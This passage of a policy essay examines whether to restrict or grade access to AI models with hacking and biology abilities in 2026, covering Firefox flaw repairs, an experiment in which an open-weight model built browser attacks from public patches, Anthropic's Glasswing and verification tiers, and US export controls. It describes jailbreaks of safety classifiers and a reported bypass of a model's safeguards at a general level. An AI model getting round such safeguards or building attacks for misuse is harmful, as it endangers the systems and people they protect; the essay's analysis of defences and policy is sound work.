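Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year. Inspectors could start by watching a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls would become both more invasive and less effective.

She would therefore treat the delay as an adaptation buffer and use it to prepare for what attackers will soon be able to do. Developers can lengthen the buffer by releasing open versions of new capabilities later. Better forecasts also help, because preparation can start before any model has the capability. She thinks the buffer for AI that can help novices make known pathogens has already begun.

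Toner doesn't promise that this will work. Several new threats might arrive at once, or hospitals and power companies might take too long to change. She also limits the argument to human misuse and is much less confident that society could adapt to AI that escapes human control.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides an attack into five stages: the development of a capability, its spread, its harmful use, the initial harm and the wider impact. Restrictions on AI act on development and spread. Adaptation measures act on the later stages by making harmful use harder or less attractive (avoid), stopping it from succeeding (defend), or limiting the damage afterwards (remedy). The table adapts the paper's examples of attacks on infrastructure and applies the same scheme to a pandemic.

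| | Attack on a power grid | Engineered pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid | International agreements to prosecute attackers | Checks on orders of DNA and on the customers |
| Defend | Repaired software, shared warnings, AI that detects intrusions | Protective masks and clean indoor air |
| Remedy | Spare equipment and plans for rapid repair | Early detection, treatments and vaccines |

Bernardi and colleagues see these measures as a complement to restrictions. They also point out that better adaptation makes it possible to release more AI openly without accepting more harm.

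### Firefox: a race between repair and attack

The web browser Firefox is an unusually well-documented test of what a head start can achieve. Its maker, Mozilla, used early access to Mythos Preview to search the browser's code and found 271 security flaws, which it fixed in a single release in April 2026 (Mozilla, *The zero-days are numbered*). *Who has access to Claude Mythos-tier models (and beyond) will redefine cybersecurity* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Firefox received 423 security fixes that month, compared with 31 in April 2025. Most of the 271 flaws were of lower severity, and some were in code that no human team would have checked by hand.

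Mozilla concluded that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively". It reasons that attackers used to benefit from hidden flaws that took months of expert work to find, and that if AI makes all of them easy to find, the owner can remove them first. Removing them still takes people. Help Net Security's *What Mozilla learned running an AI security bug hunting pipeline on Firefox* (2026) reports that over 100 contributed code to the repairs. It also reports that an earlier change to the browser's design blocked every attempt the model made to use one method of attack, without anyone having to find a new flaw.

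Six months later, Epoch AI tested whether an attacker could use the repairs to build attacks. Firefox's code is public, so people can see a repair before the updated browser reaches users. For each Firefox release it tested, Epoch AI gave GLM 5.3 that version of the browser and the public changes made since. The model built working attacks on all six releases it tried, for roughly $1,000 each. A victim only had to visit a web page for the attacker to read a file on their computer.

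According to *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), a Russian news report on the experiment, each attack took the model 12 to 48 hours and also relied on an unpublished flaw. Mozilla fixed that flaw on 27 October after Epoch AI reported it. A similar attempt on Google's Chrome browser cost around $100,000 and failed, although a stronger model might succeed.

The April repairs had not removed every serious flaw, and anybody could download the model the attacker used. Months of early access can help the software's owner find old flaws, but once a new repair becomes visible, there may be only a day or two to get it to users before attackers can exploit the flaw it fixes. Mozilla has responded by changing how it publishes repairs. Thomas explains in *Firefox : pourquoi Mozilla veut éviter de publier certains correctifs en même temps* that Mozilla wants to avoid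 revealing repairs to different layers of protection at the same time, because an attacker usually has to break through more than one. Mozilla already keeps some tests that could reveal a flaw confidential until users can get the update.

Firefox is relatively easy to defend because it has a skilled security team and a way to update millions of computers over the internet. A hospital may depend on old equipment that it cannot switch off for repairs and whose maker has gone out of business. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the critic Papadatos says that hospitals cannot adapt as quickly as criminals, who can change their tactics in a week. Such organisations may need isolated networks, spare equipment and practice in working without computers more than they need a better tool for finding flaws.

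### What could be ready before a pandemic

Checks on DNA orders could be among the fastest biological defences to expand. Companies that make DNA can compare each order with the genomes of dangerous pathogens and ask customers why they need the DNA. Toner cites the screening rules in President Biden's executive order on AI as an example. The basic software already exists, so a government could plausibly extend the checks to every supplier in its country within a year. Suppliers abroad are a bigger problem, because an attacker needs only one that doesn't check. The checks also have to recognise disguised orders and sequences unlike those of known pathogens.

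Earlier detection can make a large difference because epidemics grow exponentially. If infections double every d days, finding an outbreak k days earlier reduces the number of people infected when the response begins by a factor of:

2^(k/d)

If infections double every five days, a warning that comes a month earlier comes when there are 64 times fewer infections, though it helps only if people act on it. Hospitals and airports could start testing more samples within months, but a network that reliably finds an unknown pathogen in many countries would take longer to build.

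Protective equipment needs no scientific breakthrough. Good reusable masks work against many airborne pathogens, including ones nobody has seen before, so a government can buy them without guessing which pathogen an attacker would choose. A country could probably store enough masks for its hospital, food, water and power workers within a year or two if it paid factories in advance. The stockpile could keep essential services running while scientists worked on a treatment, though it would not stop a pandemic.

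Vaccines take the longest. The first widely used COVID-19 vaccines became available less than a year after scientists published the virus's genome, which was exceptionally fast but still too late for millions of people. Governments can shorten the wait by preparing factories and funding drugs that work against whole families of viruses, as Toner suggests.

A buffer of six months to a year would therefore give a determined government enough time to tighten DNA screening and stockpile some supplies, but not enough to make a population safe from a new pathogen.

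### Resilience or restriction?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, want policymakers to put resilience first. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that a model often can't distinguish harmful work from harmless. A persuasive email, for example, might be advertising or fraud. They say the recipient's email system is a better place to stop the fraud. They also warn that confining powerful AI to a few organisations creates single points of failure.

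A dangerous AI capability would be hard to restrict for long. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that controls on nuclear weapons have required an international agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. Those controls were enforceable partly because enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck. AI has no equally durable bottleneck, because the amount of computing needed to reach a given capability keeps falling.

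Many defences, such as a stock of masks, also don't give anyone exclusive access to AI. But a government could abuse some other defences. Pilz and colleagues note that protecting people from AI manipulation might involve monitoring their private messages, and that automated network defences might need permission to act without human approval.

The main objection, from Amodei, is that attackers might build a pandemic weapon quickly, while defences would take years. Pilz and colleagues think governments might have to block the spread of such capabilities entirely. Narayanan and Kapoor's example of fraud is different because people can improve an email system after the first thousand frauds, whereas a society might not survive long enough to learn from its first engineered pandemic.

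This objection justifies restricting access only while the restriction achieves a useful delay, and the delay does little good if nobody builds defences. For most hacking abilities, where defenders can act quickly and the same tools help them, resilience should come first and restrictions should be short. For help with pandemic weapons, restriction should come first, because the defences are slow and one failure could kill millions. Even there, restriction can't be the whole plan. If an equally capable open-weight model appears within a year, the restriction will have delayed access by a year at most.

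### When access could be widened

A restriction meant to buy time should end when people have used the time well enough. The developer's opinion that the world is ready would be weak evidence, since it has an interest in the answer, so the conditions should be ones that outsiders can check:

- **Software:** independent testers, using the model in question without safeguards, fail to break into fully updated versions of the most widely used programs at a cost that criminals could afford. Most users also receive each repair before the model can turn it into an attack. For Firefox, that currently means within about 12 hours of the repair becoming visible.
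- **Essential services:** hospitals, water companies and power companies have shown in unannounced exercises that they can keep people alive during a long computer failure and restore their systems from clean copies.
- **DNA orders:** testers who place disguised orders with suppliers in many countries find that almost all of them refuse. A high average is not enough if one easily accessible supplier still fills the orders.
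- **Outbreaks:** exercises show that health services can detect an unfamiliar pathogen while there are still few infections, and that essential workers can get protective equipment within days.

Meeting the software and service conditions would justify wider access to hacking abilities, even if the biological conditions are not met. Biology needs a stricter standard because DNA checks and masks reduce the danger without removing it. Before everyone gets access to the most dangerous biological abilities, governments should also be able to produce an effective treatment or vaccine fast enough to stop a new pathogen from spreading widely.

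A restriction should also come up for review when an open-weight model shows the same dangerous ability in independent tests. Withholding the closed model then protects much less, since attackers have an alternative, while its owners may still benefit from keeping it to themselves. The restriction could still be justified if the closed model were much cheaper, more reliable or easier to use for harm. Testers can measure those differences by giving both models the same task and comparing how often they succeed, how much they cost and how much skill the user needs.

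## Can access be graded by user and purpose?

A developer can give a dangerous ability to some users and withhold it from others. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both sold the public versions of their strongest models with some abilities blocked, and lifted some of the blocks for people and organisations that had passed a check. Graded access could keep most attackers away from the dangerous abilities without reserving them for the developer. But so far the developers have decided who passes, sometimes together with the US government.

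### From structured access to tiers

In the basic arrangement, the developer keeps the model's weights and offers access through an interface it controls. The researcher Toby Shevlane described this in 2022 as "structured access".

To treat users differently, the developer also has to know something about them, so applicants prove their identity, explain what they want the model for, and may have to show evidence such as a professional certificate. If the developer approves an application, it loosens the safeguards on that account, but only for the approved kind of work. Many of these safeguards are separate screening programs called classifiers, so everyone can use the same model. The developer monitors what approved users do and can withdraw the permission.

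Some developers also stage a release, giving an ability to a few users first and to everyone later. During the first months, a staged release looks like permanent tiers of access, but it creates much less lasting inequality, provided everyone does eventually get access.

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, extend the idea to all AI systems. Tier 1 is for learning. Its systems would be deliberately weak, and anyone could download them. Tier 2 is for research and business, with more identification and monitoring as the systems become more capable. Tier 3 is for frontier AI, which only vetted organisations could use, with full records and no downloadable weights. Each system gets a rating from 1 to 3 on four scales, and the highest rating decides its tier:

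tier = max(capability, autonomy, stakes of the field, declared use and proven safety)

A moderately capable model that acts for long periods without supervision could therefore be placed in Tier 3, and a company could not get a frontier model into Tier 1 by calling it a tutor. Toh and Jain want regulators, such as national AI safety institutes, to assign the tiers, because nobody independently verifies a developer's own ratings.

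The scheme is much more precise about sorting AI systems than about sorting people. Tier 3 access depends on "legitimate need" and organisational responsibility, but Toh and Jain don't explain how a regulator would establish either. They also accept that restricting frontier models concentrates capability in fewer hands, and that a generous Tier 2 reduces this concentration without eliminating it. The companies that graded access in 2026 had to sort people somehow, and Anthropic documented its attempt in the most detail.

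### Project Glasswing

In *Project Glasswing* (7 April 2026), Anthropic explained why it was withholding Mythos Preview. The model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years, and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. Anthropic attributed this skill to the model's general ability at programming and reasoning, which suggests that it could not simply have left out the ability to hack. Anthropic also had no safeguards it trusted to block dangerous uses.

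Anthropic gave the model to organisations whose software many others depend on. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They were to use it for defensive security work and share what they learned as far as they could. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, after which partners would pay $25 per million tokens sent to the model and $125 per million tokens it generated. Anthropic also gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software.

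Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries joined the project in June, many of them in power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners by how many people an attack could affect is sensible if the aim is to protect as many people as possible quickly, but it favours large institutions and their suppliers by design. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations had spent the previous two months lobbying Anthropic for access.

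The partners found flaws much faster than anyone could repair them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reports that they had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May. The internet company Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Anthropic had also used the model to scan over 1,000 open-source projects, and the model flagged 6,202 flaws as high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of these. About 91% were real, but only 62% were as serious as the model had estimated.

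Maintainers had fixed far fewer flaws. They had repaired 75 of the 530 serious ones that Anthropic had reported to them. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, counted flaws of every severity and found that maintainers had confirmed repairs for 97 of 1,596, about 6%. These figures are early, because many reports were new and a serious flaw took two weeks on average to repair. Still, several maintainers told Anthropic they were overloaded, and some asked it to send reports more slowly.

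Over roughly the same period, business customers using Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model already on general sale, repaired more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic says this is because the companies were fixing their own code, whereas open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. The comparison is loose, because the flaws probably differed in difficulty and importance. But it suggests that in many places repairs were limited by a shortage of people to make them, and that longer exclusive access would have achieved little without those people.

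Anthropic expected many other companies to have equally capable models within 6 to 12 months. The lower figure was roughly right, judging by GLM 5.3, the open-weight model that later broke into Firefox. The head start was therefore short, and it most helped organisations like Mozilla that had paid staff ready to use it.

### One model under two names

On 9 June, less than three months after withholding Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. When Fable's classifiers detect a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model by distillation, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is aware of the switch. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. The Glasswing partners received the same model, under the name Mythos 5, without the blocks on hacking and at the same price.

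For most people, the public version was therefore as good as the restricted one. But the effect of the blocks varied widely by profession, since a novelist might never run into them and a virologist would do so all day.

The split protects people only if the classifiers resist jailbreaks well. Jailbreaks are tricks for getting around safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works on nearly any request. Participants in a bounty programme found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of attempts, but the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one during a brief test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely, and aims to make them so slow and expensive that it can catch attackers before they use them on a large scale.

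A developer needs records to catch misuse of its most capable models. Anthropic began keeping all traffic with models of this class for 30 days, including traffic from business customers, some of whom previously had agreements that it would store nothing. It promised not to train models on the data and to log every time an employee looked at it. A law firm or hospital may still find this hard to accept. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic announced a system that stores the records on the customer's own cloud infrastructure, with the customer normally carrying out any human review. This protects privacy better, but it means that an untrustworthy customer would normally be the one reviewing its own use.

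In August Anthropic started grading access by the product a user receives as well as by who the user is. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a tool that scans a customer's code with Mythos 5 and returns a list of flaws and suggested repairs. The customer cannot give the model other instructions, such as to write an attack. The tool requires less trust in each customer, so a company can offer it to many more of them. A list of flaws would still help an attacker who managed to submit somebody else's code. The tool is meant only for code the customer owns, but ownership is easier to check for a company's private files than for open-source software that anyone can copy.

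### Who can get the less restricted versions

In October, Anthropic replaced its single level of approval for security work with three levels. The table summarises the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Authorised test attacks, writing code that exploits flaws | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
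| Who may apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Number of users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

An individual needs government photo identification and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its registration number and describes its security work. For Red Team Access, a testing firm can show an accreditation or recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without these can qualify with a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for Specialized Access. Anthropic forbids extortion, election interference and mass destruction of data at every access level.

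OpenAI's equivalent is called Daybreak. In May it had three levels, according to CyberScoop: the ordinary GPT-5.5, the same model with "Trusted Access for Cyber" for defensive work, and GPT-5.5-Cyber for specialised work under controlled conditions. Morris's *Daybreak Blue and Red Give Defenders New Access to Frontier AI* describes two later levels for approved defenders. Blue adjusts the safeguards of a general model, much as Anthropic does. Red offers specialised models, including one intended for requests that general models often refuse, such as developing working exploits.

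Both companies now also put their models into products that security companies sell, so a hospital can benefit without applying for access. *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands* (Mboizi, 2026) reports that OpenAI promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support, to be used over six months, while Anthropic's August fund for open-source security was $35 million in credits. Both sums are largely valued at the companies' own prices, so neither measures how much help defenders received.

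Biologists have waited longer for access. Fable 5 launched with nearly all biology blocked. In August Anthropic cut the interruptions by about 85% but kept professional research blocked. It argued that harmless and harmful work can look the same. Making a live vaccine, for example, involves growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. Also in August, Anthropic offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions, but biologists and chemists could use only its Opus models. A separate programme developed with the US government had just enrolled its first participants. By November, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, life scientists could apply to use the newest Mythos model.

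Approval in one field does not lift the blocks in the other. The blocks on hacking still apply to a biologist in the programme, and the blocks on biology still apply to a security tester. This limits what a dishonest user can do after passing a single check.

There are good reasons to expand access more slowly in biology than in cybersecurity. A bank can confirm that it agreed to a security firm's test attack, but nobody can consent on behalf of everyone a pathogen might infect. A mistaken approval in biology could also do far more damage, and the damage would be harder to reverse. But delay harms patients if it holds up treatments, and a small American pilot programme does little for a laboratory in another country working on a local outbreak.

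### How many people would a good check turn away?

Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced tools for cyber defence. At that scale, even an accurate check makes many mistakes.

In an invented example, 1 million people apply for access and 10 of them are malicious. A check stops 90% of the malicious applicants and wrongly refuses 5% of the honest ones. It therefore stops 9 attackers, lets 1 through and turns away about 50,000 honest people, or more than 5,500 for each attacker stopped.

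A stricter check might stop 99% of the attackers but refuse 20% of the honest applicants. On average, this would stop 0.9 more attackers and turn away another 150,000 honest people. That could be worthwhile if the remaining attacker might start a pandemic. It would probably be a mistake for ordinary hacking tools, because many of those 150,000 people would be trying to protect systems that would then stay vulnerable to attackers who use other models.

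Anthropic lets refused applicants try again after seven days, which also changes the result. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a second application would reduce the number of honest people refused from 50,000 to 2,500, but raise the expected number of attackers admitted from 1 to 1.9. After ten attempts, which would take a little over two months plus review time, the expected number would be 6.5 of the 10 attackers. Real attempts aren't independent, because reviewers can remember a forged document and attackers can learn from each refusal. Repeated applications should therefore get closer scrutiny.

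The example overstates how much the check helps because it treats all attackers alike. The people who get past the check are likely to be patient and well prepared, and they are also the most likely to succeed in an attack. Stopping 90% of malicious applicants could therefore remove much less than 90% of the danger. Monitoring helps because it can detect misuse after people's documents have passed. If the report that outsiders used Mythos Preview through a vendor was right, it failed in that early case because those users had never applied.

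The 5% of honest people who are refused will tend to be those with fewer credentials and less administrative help. A volunteer who maintains an important program from home may have no certificates, no company email address and nobody to fill in the forms, while a bank's security team has all three.

### Does "trusted" come to mean "powerful"?

Whether access can be graded by user and purpose was the main issue in a July 2026 dispute over *Proposal: The Glasswing Standard*, a post on an online forum. The post proposed that all major developers give new models to the same group of organisations before releasing them. Each organisation would regularly publish its opinion on whether the model was safe. At first the opinions would only be advisory, and outsiders could compare them with what happened later to learn whose judgement was good. Governments could then add formal requirements, such as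 approval by a large majority of the group. Releases might also wait until few new flaws were being reported.

A critic replied that any such group would consist of established organisations and those they vouched for, which would widen the gap between people who already had power and everyone else. The critic also doubted that the checks would exclude the right people. Governments have the strongest motives to develop biological weapons, and public agencies and private firms break into computers on a large scale. Many of these organisations would pass checks that many of their targets would fail. Attackers would work to get approved because hacking is their job, whereas defenders often have other jobs and less patience for forms.

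The author answered that the period would last only two or three months and that partners would spend it testing the model and repairing software. Developers could review how partners used the model, which is easier with a few dozen organisations than with the whole public. Different organisations could also take turns. Besides, companies have always been free to make private deals with favoured partners, and governments have long vetted people for secret work.

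The critic was not persuaded, because the organisations taking turns would probably have the same interests and ties to one another. Security clearances require a far more invasive investigation of each person than anyone was proposing, and they favour people who support the existing system. The critic conceded that early access would be less worrying if the public later got exactly the same model. That was hard to believe after Fable, which lacked many of the abilities that the first users of Mythos had received.

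The author's point about review holds only when someone can see the records. Anthropic allows some organisations in its programme to use the models without data retention, so it could not later read what they had done. Anthropic's rules support the critic's point about governments, because they set out how a government team that carries out test attacks can qualify for Red Team Access. Such a team may well be defending its own country's hospitals, but Anthropic relies on the government's assurance that somebody with authority over the systems has approved each test.

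Two or three months is also a long time compared with the gap between releases. Anthropic released Mythos Preview in April, Mythos 5 in June, Mythos 5.1 in September and Mythos 5.2 in November. If the same partners had received each model two or three months before the public, they would have been about one generation ahead all year. Rotation would spread this advantage among the partners but give none of it to anyone outside the group.

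The split between Fable and Mythos avoids that problem. The public got Fable 5 on the day the partners got Mythos 5, so nobody had to wait for help with research, strategy or most programming. These general abilities matter a great deal to anyone who wants to gain power or resist it. The drawback is a lasting gap in access to hacking and biology abilities. When developers can reliably block a model's dangerous abilities, this split is better than delaying the whole model. When they can't, as Anthropic believed was the case in April, a delay is easier to defend, and the author's proposal for public reports would make it less arbitrary.

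The difference in access has also narrowed since the dispute. In April about 50 organisations had access to Mythos. By November an individual with a paid account and a passport could apply to use its defensive abilities. The critic's fear that the division would be permanent has come true for writing exploits and for unsupervised work on pathogens, but much less for finding and confirming flaws.

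### Which rules would answer the objections?

Published criteria are the most direct answer to the charge that developers trust those who already have power, because they replace lobbying with a list that anyone can read and criticise. Anthropic's list improves on its choice of partners in April but still favours established firms. A large company can satisfy one requirement with a recognised security certificate or a bug bounty programme that has run for a year, while an independent researcher, however skilled, cannot get Red Team Access. Anthropic could let a respected open-source foundation or university vouch for such researchers, though that institution might make mistakes. Publishing how many applicants it refuses, by type and country, would show whether the criteria work as intended.

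Applicants also need a way to appeal when a company applies its criteria badly. Anthropic's rules let applicants apply again but mention no appeal to anyone outside the company. Anthropic also reserves the right to withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees a violation of its policies. An outside panel could correct unfair refusals and would make it harder to cut off a competitor or critic on a pretext. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body might be the ideal home for large security projects of this kind in the medium term. Appeals would let through a few more attackers, so the panel should see the evidence of danger as well as the applicant's complaint. A suspected attacker's access could stay suspended while the panel decides.

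Time limits address the objection that early access gives a lasting advantage. An exclusive period should end on a date set in advance unless the developer can show outsiders that a specific danger remains. Without such a date, a company that sells access to a scarce ability has a reason to keep finding new dangers. Individual approvals should expire too, since staff leave and firms change owners. Partners could also agree not to use the early version to develop products for sale. That would address Axios's concern that they might build things their competitors can't match, but it would conflict with the companies' plan to reach small customers through security vendors.

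Small defenders need money and suitable tools as well as permission to use a model. The volunteers who asked Anthropic to slow down already had reports they lacked the time to act on, so money for maintainers could do more good than credits for finding more flaws. A tool that returns only repairs is more useful to a rural hospital than a model it has no one to operate. But if hospitals can get these tools only through a few approved vendors, those vendors gain a privileged position, so the developers should admit new vendors on the same published terms.

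Foreign institutions are in the weakest position to get access. Glasswing reached over 15 countries in June, but Mythos 5.1 went only to American organisations at first, while Anthropic coordinated a wider release with the US government. A US government order in June had already interrupted all access to Mythos 5. A flaw in widely used software endangers a water company in Kenya as much as one in Ohio. Reserving places for foreign hospitals, utilities and public testing institutes would help them repair their systems. It would also prevent knowledge of what the model can do from being limited to one government's friends. Allied governments could vouch for applicants, but that would not help a human rights group whose own government refused to do so.

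Anthropic's programme also recognises too few purposes to deal with concentrated power. Its evidence lists for Red Team Access cover security firms, companies' own testers and government teams, but not a legislature's investigators, a court's experts or auditors examining how an executive agency uses the same model. These people would need enough access to reproduce what the agency did, though not to attack a power grid. They would also need the right to see the agency's records, and both rights would need to be set by rules that neither the agency nor the developer could change on its own.

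## What happened when the US government chose who got access?

Anthropic itself chose the first users of Mythos Preview, and critics objected to a private company deciding who deserved protection. In June 2026 the US government took over part of that choice. This could have been an improvement, because officials answer to voters, legislators and courts. But the officials kept the rules and the list of approved users secret, so all three had little basis for judging the government's decisions.

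### A voluntary review

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. He had called off an earlier signing because he didn't want the government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Previous drafts gave the government access to new models for 90 days before release, and the final version cut this to a maximum of 30. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* reports that Trump's adviser David Sacks called the shorter period "a game changer", because developers could comply without delaying releases.

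The order appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under it, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, uses a classified test to decide whether a model is good enough at hacking to count as a "covered frontier model". The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days. Trusted partners, whom the developer and the government select together, get access next. The order's stated aim is to better defend government networks and critical infrastructure, and it mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among those that should get help.

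Participation is voluntary, and under section 3(c) the scheme cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. The test covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at breaking into networks would not qualify for review, even though the case for restriction is strongest in biology.

Critics thought the scheme was too weak or badly designed. Before the order, Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that no federal law governed how companies test or release the most powerful AI, and that no agency had clear authority to step in when something went wrong. She wanted Congress to require safety plans and outside audits, and to accredit private inspectors who would work inside the companies. Mowshowitz's *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*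 quotes her and reports that Dean Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo both thought the order's particular arrangement was probably worse than nothing.

The government already had a civilian unit for testing models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which published some of its results. About a week after the signing, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told CAISI to stop publishing while they carried out the order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The unit kept testing, but outsiders lost one of the few official sources on what the models could do.

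### Ninety minutes' notice

Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale. The letter barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to the *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026), which the non-profit Protect Democracy filed when it later sued for the government's records. Anthropic could not reliably separate foreign users from Americans, so it switched both models off for everyone.

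The government was reacting to a report from Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider, about a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Officials saw this as proof of a threat to national security. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that a senior official told Politico the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Officials had some reason to worry, because British testers had already made progress towards a universal jailbreak, which could have given any subscriber the hacking abilities that Anthropic meant for vetted defenders.

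Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. A user asked the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and the model found a few minor ones that were already known. Other public models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no developer could release a new model.

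Many security experts agreed with Anthropic. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who now works at an AI security company, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risks beyond those of other public models. He said almost nobody in his field believed there was "any factual basis for this action", according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*. Nearly 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

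The critics had better evidence about the specific jailbreak, because they could describe the technique and compare Fable with its rivals, while the government published no analysis. But their finding doesn't show that Fable would have resisted the next technique. A government in doubt could reasonably have asked for a few days to check, but cutting off every user in the world to get that time is much harder to justify.

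The government was already in a dispute with Anthropic, which made its motives harder to judge. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a security risk after the company objected to some military uses of its models, Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Claude, and Anthropic was suing. The EFF, a digital rights group, concluded that the government was punishing a company it disliked. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* said it was hard to tell whether the action was a safety measure or an attack on the company. An official explanation with evidence might have settled the question, but without one people were bound to remain suspicious even if the officials were sincere.

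### What export controls allow

The legal basis for the order was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Exporters normally check published rules to see whether their product needs a licence. But the department can also write privately to tell one company that a particular activity now needs one, in what lawyers call an "is informed" letter. The department has often used these letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, according to the law site Just Security. They suit an emergency because officials don't have to publish them or consult anyone first.

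Export law can also treat sharing technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export, which is how a trade rule could apply to a foreign engineer working in San Francisco. Formally, the letter required Anthropic to get a licence for each foreign user and did not ban the models. But because Anthropic had hundreds of millions of customers, the requirement had the same practical effect as a ban.

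Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, called the legal authority for the order against Anthropic plausible and the facts murky in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). The order was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, so no court had tested that use. The Harvard Law Review notes that it is unsettled whether a company exports anything when a person abroad sends a prompt and gets a reply, since the weights stay on the company's servers and only the reply crosses the border. If a reply counts as an export, the government can regulate nearly every online AI service this way, but otherwise the order had a much weaker legal basis.

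### About twenty customers

Two weeks later, on Friday 26 June, both leading companies were releasing models to users whom the government had approved. Anthropic announced that it could give Mythos 5 to some "trusted" American organisations again. At the government's request, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol, then its most capable model, to about 20 customers, which it did not name. OpenAI said that the model was better at finding and repairing flaws than at carrying out attacks, and that it did not cross OpenAI's own danger threshold.

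OpenAI complied but objected to the arrangement becoming permanent, because it would keep good tools from developers, businesses, security workers and foreign partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea", but he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers", according to TechCentral. The distinction is useful because the NSA may well be better than anyone at judging a model, but knowing how to break codes doesn't help much in judging thousands of hospitals, banks and software firms.

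The Commerce Department lifted its controls on 30 June, and the public had access to Fable again by 1 July, but the government kept a role in choosing partners. On 17 July CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak now needed government approval for their partner lists. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*).

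Constantin's article linked these approvals to GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse that the White House had launched three days earlier to coordinate work on finding and fixing software flaws. But the National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* describes the clearinghouse as separate from the review of new models. Even people who followed the subject professionally could not easily tell which programme did what.

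### Rules that outsiders could not read

Officials finished the voluntary framework around 1 August, the deadline in the June order, and briefed a handful of companies on 4 August. They told the companies they would not publish it. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* points out that a firm outside the meeting might not volunteer for a review it didn't know about.

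Some of the framework's contents leaked. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reports that it applied to closed American models with the strongest hacking abilities, probably those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta and SpaceX might not have to take part. American open-weight models were exempt, and Chinese developers were unlikely to volunteer. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a lobbyist who said the framework was the wrong tool for Chinese open models such as Kimi K3. The government was therefore reviewing models that a company can still withdraw, but not open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw after release. This makes some sense because the closed models were several months ahead, but the protection lasts only until open models catch up.

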